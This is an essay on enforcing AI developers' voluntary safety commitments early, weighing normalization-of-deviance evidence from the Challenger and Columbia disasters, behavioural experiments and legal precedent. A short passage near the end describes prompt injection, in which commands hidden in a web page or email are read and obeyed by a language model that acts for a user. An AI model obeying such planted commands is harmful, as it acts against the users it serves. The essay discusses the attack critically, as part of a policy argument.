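# Enforcing AI safety rules while the stakes are low

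## What does it mean to enforce a safety rule before it matters?

A safety commitment is a public statement by an AI developer that it will or will not do something to limit risk, whether or not a law backs it. Developers have published many of these since 2023, and the most detailed ones deal with dangers from models that did not exist when the companies wrote them. A developer can therefore break such a commitment, at least for a while, without hurting anybody. People who follow AI policy disagree about how to respond when this happens. Some want strict enforcement from the beginning, because each tolerated breach leaves the rule weaker by the time a breach could be catastrophic. Others regard the earliest rules as rough drafts and think that enforcing them to the letter is itself harmful.

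Suppose a developer promises to test its most capable model for dangerous abilities every three months. One test is due on 1 March, but the team is busy with a product launch and runs it on 8 March. The model has barely changed since December, so it passes, as everybody could have predicted. The delay harms nobody. Should anyone object to it?

The effects of that one delay don't justify an objection by themselves. The case for objecting rests on later tests, especially a future test that the model would fail, when a week's delay would give the public another week to use a dangerous system. Those who favour early enforcement say that the time to insist on the date is now, while insisting is easy. Enforcement can be quite mild. Somebody with standing to complain points out the late test, and the company has to explain the delay and fix its cause. Fines and halted releases are harsher measures,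 and the thesis doesn't require them for a week's delay.

Strict enforcement may come too late if it starts only once the stakes are high. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025) that most industries learn from their accidents, but a bad enough AI accident might leave nobody to learn from it. It may also be hard to tell when that point has come. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported that its models had clearly approached some of the danger levels in its own policy and that it often could not tell whether they had passed them.

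### The commitments and who can enforce them

Most of the disputed promises are in frontier safety policies, published documents in which developers describe how they test their most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards they will apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

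The typical building block is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called the capability threshold, stated safeguards must be in place, with delay if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The threshold there is a model that can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction with a substantial chance of success. Karnofsky suggests a chance of more than 10 percent for somebody with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Once a model can do that, the developer must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

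Nobody can run that experiment, so companies use easier tests instead and can introduce the safeguards early, when the results suggest that the threshold is near. This works only if companies run the tests. A company that last tested in December does not know in March whether the "if" condition has been met, so even a mundane rule about testing dates is a fair example of a safety rule.

People inside the company could be the first to object to the late test. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared put an officer in charge of carrying it out and let staff report noncompliance anonymously, so an engineer who noticed the missed date would have had someone to tell. A board of directors can ask for regular reports, and the AI company Magic promises its board one every quarter. Outside evaluators can check whether a company followed its own procedures. In the same policy, Anthropic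 promised a review of this kind about once a year, limited to procedure, which would catch a late test.

The public has less information. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether they adhere to their frameworks, according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. Public anger can still push a company to comply, but Wildeford warns that this works only if people are paying attention, and that a company can abandon a voluntary promise at any time.

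Courts could help enforce companies' safety commitments in two ways. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its own rule may also break the law. Judges also often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent, so a promise that most of the industry keeps could become a standard for a company that never made it. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) that all this is too little, because the companies still write the rules and judge their own performance against them.

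### Four ways a rule can weaken

What the late test does to the three-month rule depends on how the company deals with it.

The company may commit an open breach, in which it misses the 1 March deadline, admits that the rule required that date, and claims no permission for the delay. This weakens the rule somewhat, but everyone still agrees on what it requires, so the breach is fairly easy to correct.

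An exception is a case in which a rule applies and somebody knowingly decides not to apply it, while the text stays the same. Suppose the head of research signs a note on 25 February: the launch comes first, just this once. The company now has a document showing that a launch can outrank a test, and the next team with a launch can cite it. (An escape clause is different, because it states in advance when a commitment may lapse. Had the policy allowed ten days' grace whenever the testing staff were ill, a test delayed by illness to 8 March would have complied with it. Karnofsky's primer proposes a much bigger escape clause, for the case where a rival who keeps no such commitments is close to building more capable models.)

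Reinterpretation means reading the same text in a new way so that the conduct counts as compliant. The company announces that "every three months" always meant once in each calendar quarter. By that reading, the test on 8 March was three weeks early. But it would also let the company test on 1 January and not again until 30 June, which almost doubles the longest permitted gap.

Revision, finally, is a change to the text through the procedure the rule provides. The board votes to require a test every four months and publishes the new wording with its reasons. A revision can improve a rule, so it would be odd to count every revision as a failure. Timing matters a lot, because the same new wording can look like learning if the board votes in November, after outsiders have had a chance to comment, but like an excuse for being late with a test if it votes on 27 February.

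Gallagher similarly sorts companies into those that evade their rules, ignore them or change them, and regards changing them as the failure that current laws cannot address. Some people go further and doubt that a rule is a commitment at all if its author can rewrite it at will. That argument intensified in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed what Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe as a commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of the change, one critic told an Anthropic employee that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. Another commenter objected that it was misleading to present the removal of the pause commitment as a natural development in a document that was always going to change. Karnofsky,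 who works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, disagreed with the second commenter, saying that anyone should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically.

It seems that a promise can be a commitment even if its author can change it. A statute, for example, binds people until the legislature repeals it. But a legislature mostly binds others, and courts decide what its statutes mean. A developer writes its own voluntary policy, is bound by it and interprets it, so its power to revise deserves more suspicion than a legislature's.

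### Three claims, and one against them

The argument for early enforcement runs together three claims that could be true or false separately.

Claim (a) is that tolerated breaches cause larger ones. In the example, the team learns in March that a week's delay has no consequences. In June it plans for a week's delay and takes three, and by December nobody remembers that the date was ever firm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept as normal what its own standards once treated as a warning. Willison (2025) writes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* that when organisations get away with ignoring safety protocols, they start to build that attitude into their culture. The essay *Normalization of Deviance* gives the example of parents who allow so many exceptions to a rule that it might as well not exist.

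A pattern of small breaches followed by large ones would not establish claim (a), because both can have the same cause. An understaffed team, for example, will run its tests late and also make worse mistakes, and objecting to the late tests would not fix the staffing. The claim needs evidence that tolerating small breaches led to the large ones, for instance that similar organisations drifted less when somebody objected early, or that people justified a large breach by pointing to a small one. Evidence that small breaches mostly stayed small for years with nobody policing them would count against the claim.

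Claim (b) is that early compliance informs observers about later compliance and so gives a rule credibility, the degree to which others expect a company to follow it when doing so requires sacrifice. This can be true even if claim (a) is false, since a late test may reveal that a company is careless without making it more careless. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), adds that a company loses trust when it walks back a promise, even if the promise was a mistake and walking it back is right, because people relied on that promise and will put less faith in the next one.

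The obvious worry is that testing on schedule takes so little effort that nearly any company would do it, including one that would drop the rule as soon as it threatened a major release. Claim (b) is also in some tension with the policy it is meant to support. If outsiders press the company until it tests on time, observers learn more about the outsiders than about the company. A record showing that the companies that kept easy promises were also the ones that kept difficult ones would support the claim. If companies with spotless early records broke difficult promises about as often as the rest, observers would have learned little from those early records.

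Claim (c) is that early enforcement builds the skills, procedures and authority that people will need later. *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) applies this to halting AI development altogether, arguing that doing something once makes it much easier to do again, and that nobody should want to attempt the most important action in the world for the first time when it matters. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky argues for looser commitments but still credits Anthropic's old policy with building "muscles". To make its models resist misuse for chemical and biological weapons, the company had to get many departments with different managers and priorities to work together, and Karnofsky doubts that it would have managed this without something like the policy. This is some evidence that complying with a demanding rule builds these abilities, but it doesn't show that complaining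 about a late test does.

Practice can also go badly. Commenters under the pause post had the impression that the Covid-19 lockdowns left the public less willing to accept such measures again, and one gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely. So claim (c) needs evidence that companies or regulators who had used their powers on small matters acted faster and better on large ones. The claim would be weaker if the skills did not carry over (keeping a calendar is not much like stopping a lucrative release), or if enforcers used up their goodwill on minor matters.

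Opponents accept much of this but argue that strict enforcement may entrench mistakes, because people write the first rules when they know least. Karnofsky conceded in the Carnegie Endowment primer that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two. In the earlier example, if the company will finish a much stronger model on 5 March, a test on 1 March covers a model that is about to be obsolete, while a test on 8 March covers the one that people will actually use. In that case, the three-month rule was a poor one because it didn't tie testing to changes in the model, and the team that ran late did the safer thing. A strict enforcer would have punished that team and, if claim (c) is right, would also have made the company very good at testing on schedule even when the schedule leads it to test the wrong model.

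Karnofsky also expects that people who have to carry out rules they find unreasonable will put their effort into satisfying the letter of those rules and have less time for more useful safety work. He thinks they may come to dislike safety rules in general.

This claim is stronger if early rules regularly look wrong after a few years and enforcement made them slower to change. It is weaker if organisations have managed to revise a rule while enforcing it, or if most of the "mistakes" companies found in their rules were the parts that were expensive to follow.

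Telling the two sides apart can be hard even when the facts are known. In the comments under *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, one person describes a laboratory for dangerous viruses where highly trained staff put off replacing the filters and batteries in their protective suits, and supposes that they relaxed because nothing bad had happened. Another commenter, after talking to people in biology, reports that laboratory safety rules are stricter than they need to be and that workers therefore tune them out. Both accounts are second-hand, and they explain similar conduct in opposite ways. It would help to know which rules the staff dropped. If they skipped only the ones they had always thought silly, the rules were probably at fault. If they began with those and later neglected precautions they had once thought necessary, their conduct would match what claim (a)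 predicts.

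## How do small departures from a rule become normal inside an organisation?

Diane Vaughan developed the concept of normalization of deviance while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The seal failed in one joint. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged the rings.

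Vaughan picked the Challenger case because it looked like ordinary misconduct, with managers breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule. About halfway through a year of reading testimony from the official inquiry, she changed her mind. She told Davies in an interview for Times Higher Education that the supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". Retellings often leave this out, including Willison's, which describes organisations ignoring their safety protocols. In Vaughan's book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), people mostly follow the protocols and still come to accept a dangerous design. This makes Challenger a more awkward example for supporters of strict enforcement than it first appears.

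### How damage to the O-rings became acceptable

Engineers had doubts about the joint before the first flight. In a 1977 test, they found that pressure made the joint open slightly, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted two memos of protest for a superior to sign. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, found no reply to them.

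Nobody at NASA or Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings in flight. On the second flight, in November 1981, the gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Nobody mentioned this at the top-level review before the next launch, and nobody at Marshall entered it in the problem-tracking system. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, treats this first acceptance of damage as the critical decision because it set a precedent for later ones.

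From then on, the same sequence repeated. Engineers found damage and treated it as a possible sign of danger. They analysed it, worked out why the joint could tolerate it, and recommended flying. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle came back safely. When the next damage appeared, people compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original expectation that there would be none.

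After a flight in February 1984, for instance, engineers found two more eroded O-rings. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had held its seal in the laboratory, a margin of about 5 percent. On this basis NASA flew the next mission "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". (Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches.) Nobody had hidden anything or skipped a step, but NASA now permitted a set amount of erosion, when any erosion had once been unthinkable.

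The Commission's records show the damage flight by flight. The table covers the field joints, where workers joined the segments at the launch site, and the nozzle joints at the bottom of the boosters. The primary ring is meant to seal the joint, and the secondary ring is its backup.

| Flight | Launch | Joint temperature | Damage found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | Nov 1981 | 70°F | Erosion in one field joint |
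| STS-6 | Apr 1983 | 67°F | Signs of heat in both nozzle joints |
| 41-B | Feb 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint |
| 41-C | Apr 1984 | 63°F | Erosion in a nozzle joint, signs of heat in a field joint |
| 41-D | Aug 1984 | 70°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint, with gas past the primary ring in the nozzle joint |
| 51-C | Jan 1985 | 53°F | Erosion and gas past the primary ring in two field joints, heat on a secondary ring, gas past the primary ring in both nozzle joints |
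| 51-D | Apr 1985 | 67°F | Erosion in both nozzle joints |
| 51-B | Apr 1985 | 75°F | Erosion in both nozzle joints; one primary ring never sealed, and its backup eroded too |
| 51-G | Jun 1985 | 70°F | Erosion and gas past the primary ring in both nozzle joints |
| 51-F | Jul 1985 | 81°F | Signs of heat in one nozzle joint |
| 51-I | Aug 1985 | 76°F | Erosion in one nozzle joint |
| 61-A | Oct 1985 | 75°F | Erosion in a nozzle joint, gas past the primary ring in two field joints |
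| 61-B | Nov 1985 | 76°F | Erosion in both nozzle joints, with gas past the primary ring in one |
| 61-C | Jan 1986 | 58°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint, gas past the primary ring in the other nozzle joint |

Nine other flights came back with these joints undamaged, and the boosters from one flight sank. Engineers found damage or signs of heat on two of the first nine flights and twelve of the next fifteen.

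Damage to the rings became more frequent, and people accepted a wider range of it, but it didn't get steadily deeper. The deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a field joint occurred on the second flight. Part of the increase in frequency came from a safety check. Before each launch, workers blew air into the joints to test the seals, and NASA had raised the pressure from 50 to as much as 200 pounds per square inch to make the test more reliable. The air left holes in the putty that shielded the rings, so gas reached them more often. Engineers knew this and accepted the extra erosion because the test let them know that the rings were in the right position.

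Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* explains why people who feared for the crew's lives kept recommending launches. An undamaged flight often followed a damaged one, so the last repair seemed to have worked. The worst damage to the booster rockets' field joints came after three unusually cold nights in January 1985, but few expected such weather again. Once erosion appeared on almost every flight, engineers took its regularity as confirmation that they understood it.

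The information also lost detail as it moved up. The Presidential Commission traced an 18-page analysis of the January 1985 damage, which named low temperature as a likely factor, through NASA's layers of review. By the top layer, it had become a single chart that didn't mention temperature. Vaughan's *System Effects* calls this structural secrecy. NASA had designed the review to challenge the project's engineers, but the reviewers at the top relied on those engineers for evidence and ended up endorsing their conclusions.

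The night before the last launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. The Commission put the temperature of the joints the next morning at 31°F. But the engineers' charts also included data suggesting that the rings would seal at 30°F and data showing damage at 75°F. Managers at Marshall attacked the argument, and four managers at Thiokol reversed the recommendation. When Marshall asked for further comments, none of the engineers who still objected spoke up. The Commission compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones only afterwards. It found damage or heat in a field joint on all four launches at 63°F or below, and on three of the twenty warmer ones.

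### What would strict enforcement have changed?

Vaughan writes that NASA's managers "abided by every NASA launch decision rule". This is more convincing for the launch decisions than for the reporting around them. NASA required people at Marshall to tell the next level of management about any formal block on launching, but the Presidential Commission found that they had failed to report the one they imposed in July 1985. Still, someone had signed off on each of the most important departures from the original standard, and an inspector who checked whether the paperwork was complete would have approved most of it.

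NASA required the shuttle's systems to survive a single failure. In December 1982, Marshall conceded that the joint's backup ring might not work once the joint had opened under pressure, so the joint no longer met the requirement. Three months later, less than a week before the sixth flight, an official at headquarters signed a waiver. Two other officials told the Commission that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

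The waiver was a signed exception, and refusing it would have grounded the shuttle almost three years before the accident. But strictly following procedure would not have been enough to stop the waiver, because the procedure allowed waivers. The managers in charge also believed the backup would work in all but the worst combinations of parts, so an official who refused would have stopped the whole programme over a failure the managers thought very unlikely. After the accident, NASA took more than two and a half years to return to flight.

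The launch constraint of July 1985 better supports the case for enforcing rules. Engineers had taken apart a nozzle joint and found that its primary ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing the constraint. Under NASA's definition, it held until engineers had solved the problem or could show that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the review and checking that the earlier reasons for flying still held. He had therefore reinterpreted the rule as well as making exceptions to it, because under his reading the problem had to be reviewed before each launch but not resolved.

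If somebody had held Mulloy to the written definition, the fleet might have stayed on the ground that summer, though perhaps only briefly. Marshall blamed the failure on too weak a leak test in the nozzle joints and had already raised the test pressure, so managers could argue that the failure would not recur. Challenger leaked at a field joint, where the tests already used the higher pressure and Mulloy had imposed no constraint. Strict enforcement at the nozzle alone might therefore not have saved the crew. I think the more plausible benefit is that grounding the fleet would have given engineers time to work on both joints. One of them, Robert Ebeling, complained in October 1985 that others were delaying the repair team "by every possible means".

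On the evening before the Challenger launch, strictness about evidence worked against safety. In NASA's engineering culture, every recommendation needed quantitative support, and managers held the engineers who wanted to wait to that standard. Vaughan argues that a hunch should have been enough to stop a launch, though never enough to approve one. Stricter enforcement of NASA's existing rules would have made this mistake more likely.

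Strictly enforcing procedure would therefore have changed little by itself. Strictly enforcing the original technical standard would probably have saved the crew, but that required someone who could refuse a waiver and had no launch schedule to protect.

### Foam on Columbia

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit its left wing. The damaged wing failed as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, killing another crew of seven. NASA's design requirements had prohibited such debris from the beginning. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), cameras had recorded foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions with available images. Shuttles came back with an average of 143 dents in their heat-resistant tiles.

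The piece of foam that destroyed Columbia came from a ramp near the struts that held the shuttle to the tank. The Board confirmed foam loss from this ramp on seven of the 72 flights with good enough images. After the first known case, in 1983, NASA classified the loss as an anomaly, which meant it had to resolve the problem or prove it safe before the next launch. Managers closed the case because workers had repaired the damaged tiles, and their documents did not mention correcting the cause. After the loss in 1990, engineers drilled small vent holes in the foam. In 1992, one office closed its file on the damage as an accepted risk, while another decided that there was no safety issue. NASA did not notice the next two losses until the Board asked for a search of old pictures.

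In October 2002, the ramp shed another large piece, and the group that studied launch photographs recommended calling it an anomaly. Managers refused, although they had done so in every earlier case they had noticed. Instead, they asked for a study of the cause, due after the next launch, and later moved the deadline to after Columbia's planned return. The Board counted this among the decisions most directly linked to the accident and thought Columbia might not have flown if managers had taken the October loss more seriously.

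This is some of the best evidence in either accident for enforcing a small rule early. The rule concerned a label on a file, nobody had been hurt, and enforcing it would have required an answer before the next flight. The three earlier anomalies weaken the case, because managers had closed each of them on paper, so the label would have helped only if somebody had also insisted on a real answer.

Exceptions had become a normal part of operating the space shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The Board's main proposal was to take the power to waive technical requirements away from managers responsible for budgets and deadlines and give it to an independent authority, as the US Navy does for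 its submarines.

The Board found the same pattern in Columbia that Vaughan had described in Challenger. But she worked for the Board and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, so the finding is not fully independent confirmation of her theory, as some people treat it. The foam counts don't depend on her theory, though their interpretation partly does.

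### Drift as ordinary adaptation

Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Friendly Fire* (2000), which examines how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. A written rule required fighters to sweep the area before any other aircraft entered. Helicopter crews regularly flew in earlier, and for a long time this did no harm. The fighter pilots relied on the rule and expected no friendly aircraft ahead of them.

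Snook calls this practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Each group adapts the rules to its own daily work, usually for good reasons, while assuming that the other groups still follow the written version. This becomes dangerous on the rare day when their work has to fit together. NASA's reviewers signed off on each new level of damage, but in Iraq practice moved away from the rule without that kind of approval, so somebody who compared the two could have found the gap before the accident. Routine enforcement therefore looks more useful here than for the O-rings, but the enforcer would still have had to decide whether to correct the helicopter crews or the rule.

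The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a general model of why small departures from a rule become normal in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). An organisation operates within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can handle if it crosses the second, and it has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and workers try to avoid overwork, and together they move the organisation towards the third boundary. People notice a budget overrun or a double shift immediately, but they may not know where the safety boundary is until they cross it.

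If Rasmussen is right, an organisation will drift even if everybody in it is honest and competent, and a single act of enforcement only moves it back for a while. Resistance to the pressure therefore has to be constant. Rasmussen thought it more promising to make the boundary visible and teach people to work near it than to demand stricter compliance. He pointed out that workers rarely follow formal rules to the letter, so after an accident investigators can nearly always find somebody who broke one.

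### What happens in experiments

Accident histories can't show whether the same people would have behaved differently without the early successes. Experiments can, although the stakes are much smaller.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how a lucky escape makes people bolder. Participants judged the manager of a fictional spacecraft project who had made several careless decisions. Some read that the mission succeeded, others that it failed, and others that only luck had saved it. The lucky manager's ratings were close to the successful manager's. In another task, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm, and those who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to drive. This fits the O-ring history well, since participants seem to have felt safer without having learned anything that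 made the next drive safer.

In four laboratory studies reported in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman had participants monitor other people who had an incentive to cheat. Participants were less likely to object when the cheating grew gradually than when it jumped to the same level at once, partly because they failed to notice the slow change. This would be the most useful of the experiments for a debate about enforcement, but other researchers need to confirm it. Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in four of her other papers. She denies the misconduct.

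*The Slippery Slope* (2015), by David Welsh and colleagues, reports four studies of how people come to cheat. Participants could gain money by cheating over several rounds. Those whose temptations grew gradually ended up cheating more than those who suddenly faced a large temptation, and they found it easier to justify their cheating. The effect shrank when the researchers first prompted participants to focus on avoiding mistakes, which mildly supports intervening early.

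Nils Köbis and colleagues then found the opposite with bribery in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017). In their four experiments, people were more likely to commit a severe act of corruption when they could do so straight away than when they had begun with minor ones. This shows that small breaches don't reliably lead to large ones, even in the laboratory, although the experiments didn't directly repeat Welsh's studies, because the task was different and the payoffs stayed the same. Perhaps a single large bribe is easier to excuse than a long series of bribes.

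The experiments on cheating and bribery also differ from the NASA case. Participants in the studies by Welsh and Köbis could choose to cheat or bribe, and those in Gino and Bazerman's watched for cheating by others, whereas NASA's engineers were judging their own calculations and believed in them. Dillon and Tinsley's studies come closest to what Vaughan describes, and they support the fairly narrow claim that people take too much comfort from having got away with something. They don't show that an objection after the first lucky escape would have changed the later decisions.

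### Organisations that drift without a disaster

Researchers studied Challenger, Columbia and the helicopters because people died. NASA also granted thousands of waivers that did no harm, but these don't get book-length studies. If most organisations tolerate small departures from their rules, investigators will find such departures before nearly every accident, even if the departures rarely cause one.

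NASA's history is partial evidence against the theory that tolerating any breach leads an organisation to tolerate more. Under the same schedule, the same managers accepted some problems and not others. According to Vaughan, they always halted flights to fix problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but they came to treat ambiguous problems as normal when the shuttle seemed to be surviving them. She also warns that the successes of the reforms after Challenger are hard to see in hindsight, because nobody can list the accidents they prevented.

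Studies of a whole industry avoid the selection problem more fully. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied the world's orbital rocket launches, both successful and failed. They found that launch organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and that the lessons of failure lasted longer. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley followed American airlines from 1990 to 2007, in an industry where confidential reporting makes many near misses visible. Airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning.

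These results match Vaughan's account of which signals people overlook, and the organisations studied were not selected because they had disasters. But the results show that organisations failed to learn, not that they became less safe. An airline that doesn't improve after an ambiguous incident may stay as safe as it was before. To support claim (a), that tolerated breaches cause larger ones, researchers would have to show that the airline became more careless.

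There is also little unselected evidence on whether a stricter check prevents drift. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies US Air Force rockets without cost or schedule pressure. The Board gave a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches with this verification, against 14.6 percent for commercial launches. But the Air Force may also have bought better-tested rockets or spent more on each launch, so verification may not explain the whole difference.

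I think drift from rules is common, and success can make it worse, mainly when the warning is unclear and the people judging it also have a deadline. No one knows how often drift ends in disaster.

### Does the idea fit AI products?

In a 2025 essay, security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI, using it to describe a gradual and systemic over-reliance on the output of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, especially when companies let them act on a user's behalf. These models don't always follow their instructions, and an attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, hiding commands in a web page or email that the model reads and then obeys. In the passages quoted by Willison, Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let untrusted output trigger consequential actions, and sometimes drop human oversight altogether, because "it worked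 last time". In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for proof of security.

The reasoning is similar to that in the O-ring case. A year without incidents can mean that a product is safe or that nobody competent has attacked it yet, just as a safe landing could mean that the joint was sound or that the weather had been warm. Unlike the gas in a rocket, attackers may wait until a product is worth attacking, which makes a clean record even weaker evidence of safety.

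Rehberger doesn't establish in these passages that standards have fallen. Thiokol and NASA began with a clear expectation that gas would never reach the rings, and left dated records of each time they relaxed it. An AI company that let its model send emails without human approval from the first day may have been reckless, but it hasn't drifted. Showing drift would require evidence that a company once insisted on approval and stopped because nothing had gone wrong. Companies may have such records, and some could emerge in court, where California accuses OpenAI of missing warning signs.

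The essay also does not show that the current level of trust is too high. Willison, who shares the worry, noted in December 2025 that there were still no headline-grabbing cases of prompt injection causing real economic harm, and wondered whether anybody would care without one. That record is consistent with either a coming disaster or a risk that companies have judged correctly. A company can learn more by paying skilled people to attack its product than by counting the months without an incident, and such a test should be required before the company removes the human check.

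## When does a tolerated exception become a legal precedent?

NASA's engineers judged new damage to the O-rings against damage they had already accepted. Lawyers openly reason in much the same way, treating an earlier decision or act as a precedent, or a reason for the next one. A court that has decided a question will usually decide it the same way again, and a government whose power is in dispute will list the times it used that power and nobody objected. Constitutional history is a good place to test claim (a), that tolerated breaches cause larger ones, because the people responsible for a later breach often write down which earlier one they relied on.

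### Three pence

In 1784, Patrick Henry proposed that Virginians pay a tax to support teachers of the Christian religion. Taxpayers could choose which church received their money, and the bill asked only for "a moderate tax or contribution annually" (quoted in American Heritage, *1785 Two Hundred Years Ago*). James Madison, then a state legislator, answered with a petition, *Memorial and Remonstrance* (1785), which gives fifteen reasons to reject the bill. The third is the classic argument for resisting small breaches. Madison urged citizens to "take alarm at the first experiment on our liberties", because an authority able to take three pence from a citizen for one church could force him to conform to any other. The three pence was a hypothetical sum, equal to the British tax on a pound of tea.

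Madison argued that the size of a tax makes no difference to whether the state may levy it, so anyone who pays three pence without protest has conceded the principle. He also expected the state to use that principle again. He praised the American revolutionaries for acting before usurped power had "strengthened itself by exercise, and entangled the question in precedents".

Virginia rejected the bill and, as Lloyd notes in *James Madison's Memorial and Remonstrance*, adopted Thomas Jefferson's statute of religious liberty instead, so nobody found out whether Henry's tax would have led to anything worse. Several New England states had similar taxes, and officials there sometimes jailed Baptists who refused to pay. But Connecticut ended its tax in 1818 and Massachusetts in 1833, so in those states the first step did not lead to what Madison had called the last step, the Inquisition.

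Madison's thirteenth reason is less famous and supports the opponents of strict enforcement. He warned that attempts to enforce a law that many citizens detest "tend to enervate the laws in general".

In *Boyd v. United States* (1886), the Supreme Court made it a rule that judges should object to constitutional violations while they are still small. Customs officials in New York had seized 35 cases of plate glass over unpaid import duties, and a court made the importers produce an invoice. Although nobody had forced their way into the importers' premises, Justice Joseph Bradley held that the demand violated the constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. He reasoned that unconstitutional practices first take hold "by silent approaches and slight deviations from legal modes of procedure".

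The rule Bradley based on that invoice was too broad to last. It barred the government from using a person's business papers as evidence, even with a court order. *The Life and Times of Boyd v. United States (1886-1976)* describes how judges gradually weakened this protection as attitudes to privacy and crime changed, until the Supreme Court all but overruled the case. Epstein (2015), in *Entick v Carrington and Boyd v United States*, calls the decision "wholly misguided". Bradley had taken his principle from an English case in which the king's messengers spent four hours breaking open a writer's doors and locks, and had applied it to a routine request for one document. A court that treats a slight deviation like the worst abuse may write a rule that later judges have to weaken.

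### Breaking a rule and approving the breach

In 1942, the US Army imposed a curfew on people of Japanese ancestry on the West Coast and then forced about 112,000 of them from their homes. The Supreme Court upheld the curfew in *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943) and insisted that it was ruling only on the curfew. Eighteen months later, in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the majority relied on that ruling to uphold the removals.

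Justice Robert Jackson had joined the decision upholding the curfew in *Hirabayashi*, but he dissented in *Korematsu*. "We yielded," he wrote of the earlier case, and the Court was now treating it as having decided what it had declined to decide. Jackson distinguished between breaking a rule and approving the breach. When a commander oversteps the Constitution, "it is an incident", and the next commander may revoke the order. When a court finds the order constitutional, the principle behind it "lies about like a loaded weapon" for anyone who can claim an urgent need. Jackson wanted judges to refuse to call the orders lawful, without trying to run the war or even assess whether the removals were necessary.

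On this view, reinterpretation does more damage than an open breach because it leaves a reason others can use. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law article by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, makes a similar point about slippery slopes in general. It argues that public decisions usually need a justification, so one decision leads to another mainly through the justifications people give.

*Korematsu* is only partial evidence for claim (a). The curfew ruling made it easier for the Court to approve the removals, but it did not cause them, because the army had finished them in 1942, before the Court decided either case. The precedent Jackson warned about has also gone mostly unused. No later government has relied on *Korematsu* to detain citizens on that scale. According to ICAAD's *Korematsu v. United States*, Chief Justice John Roberts declared in 2018 that the decision "has no place in law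 under the Constitution". He was answering Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who accused the majority of using the "same dangerous logic" to uphold a ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries.

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) describes how a small decision can lead to a larger one. People may ignore a change because it is small, and then ignore the next one for the same reason. They may come to think something is acceptable because the law already allows it. Or the first step may make the second easier, as a gun register would help a government confiscate guns. Somebody can usually draw a sensible line between the two steps, but the risk depends on whether the people in charge later will draw it there.

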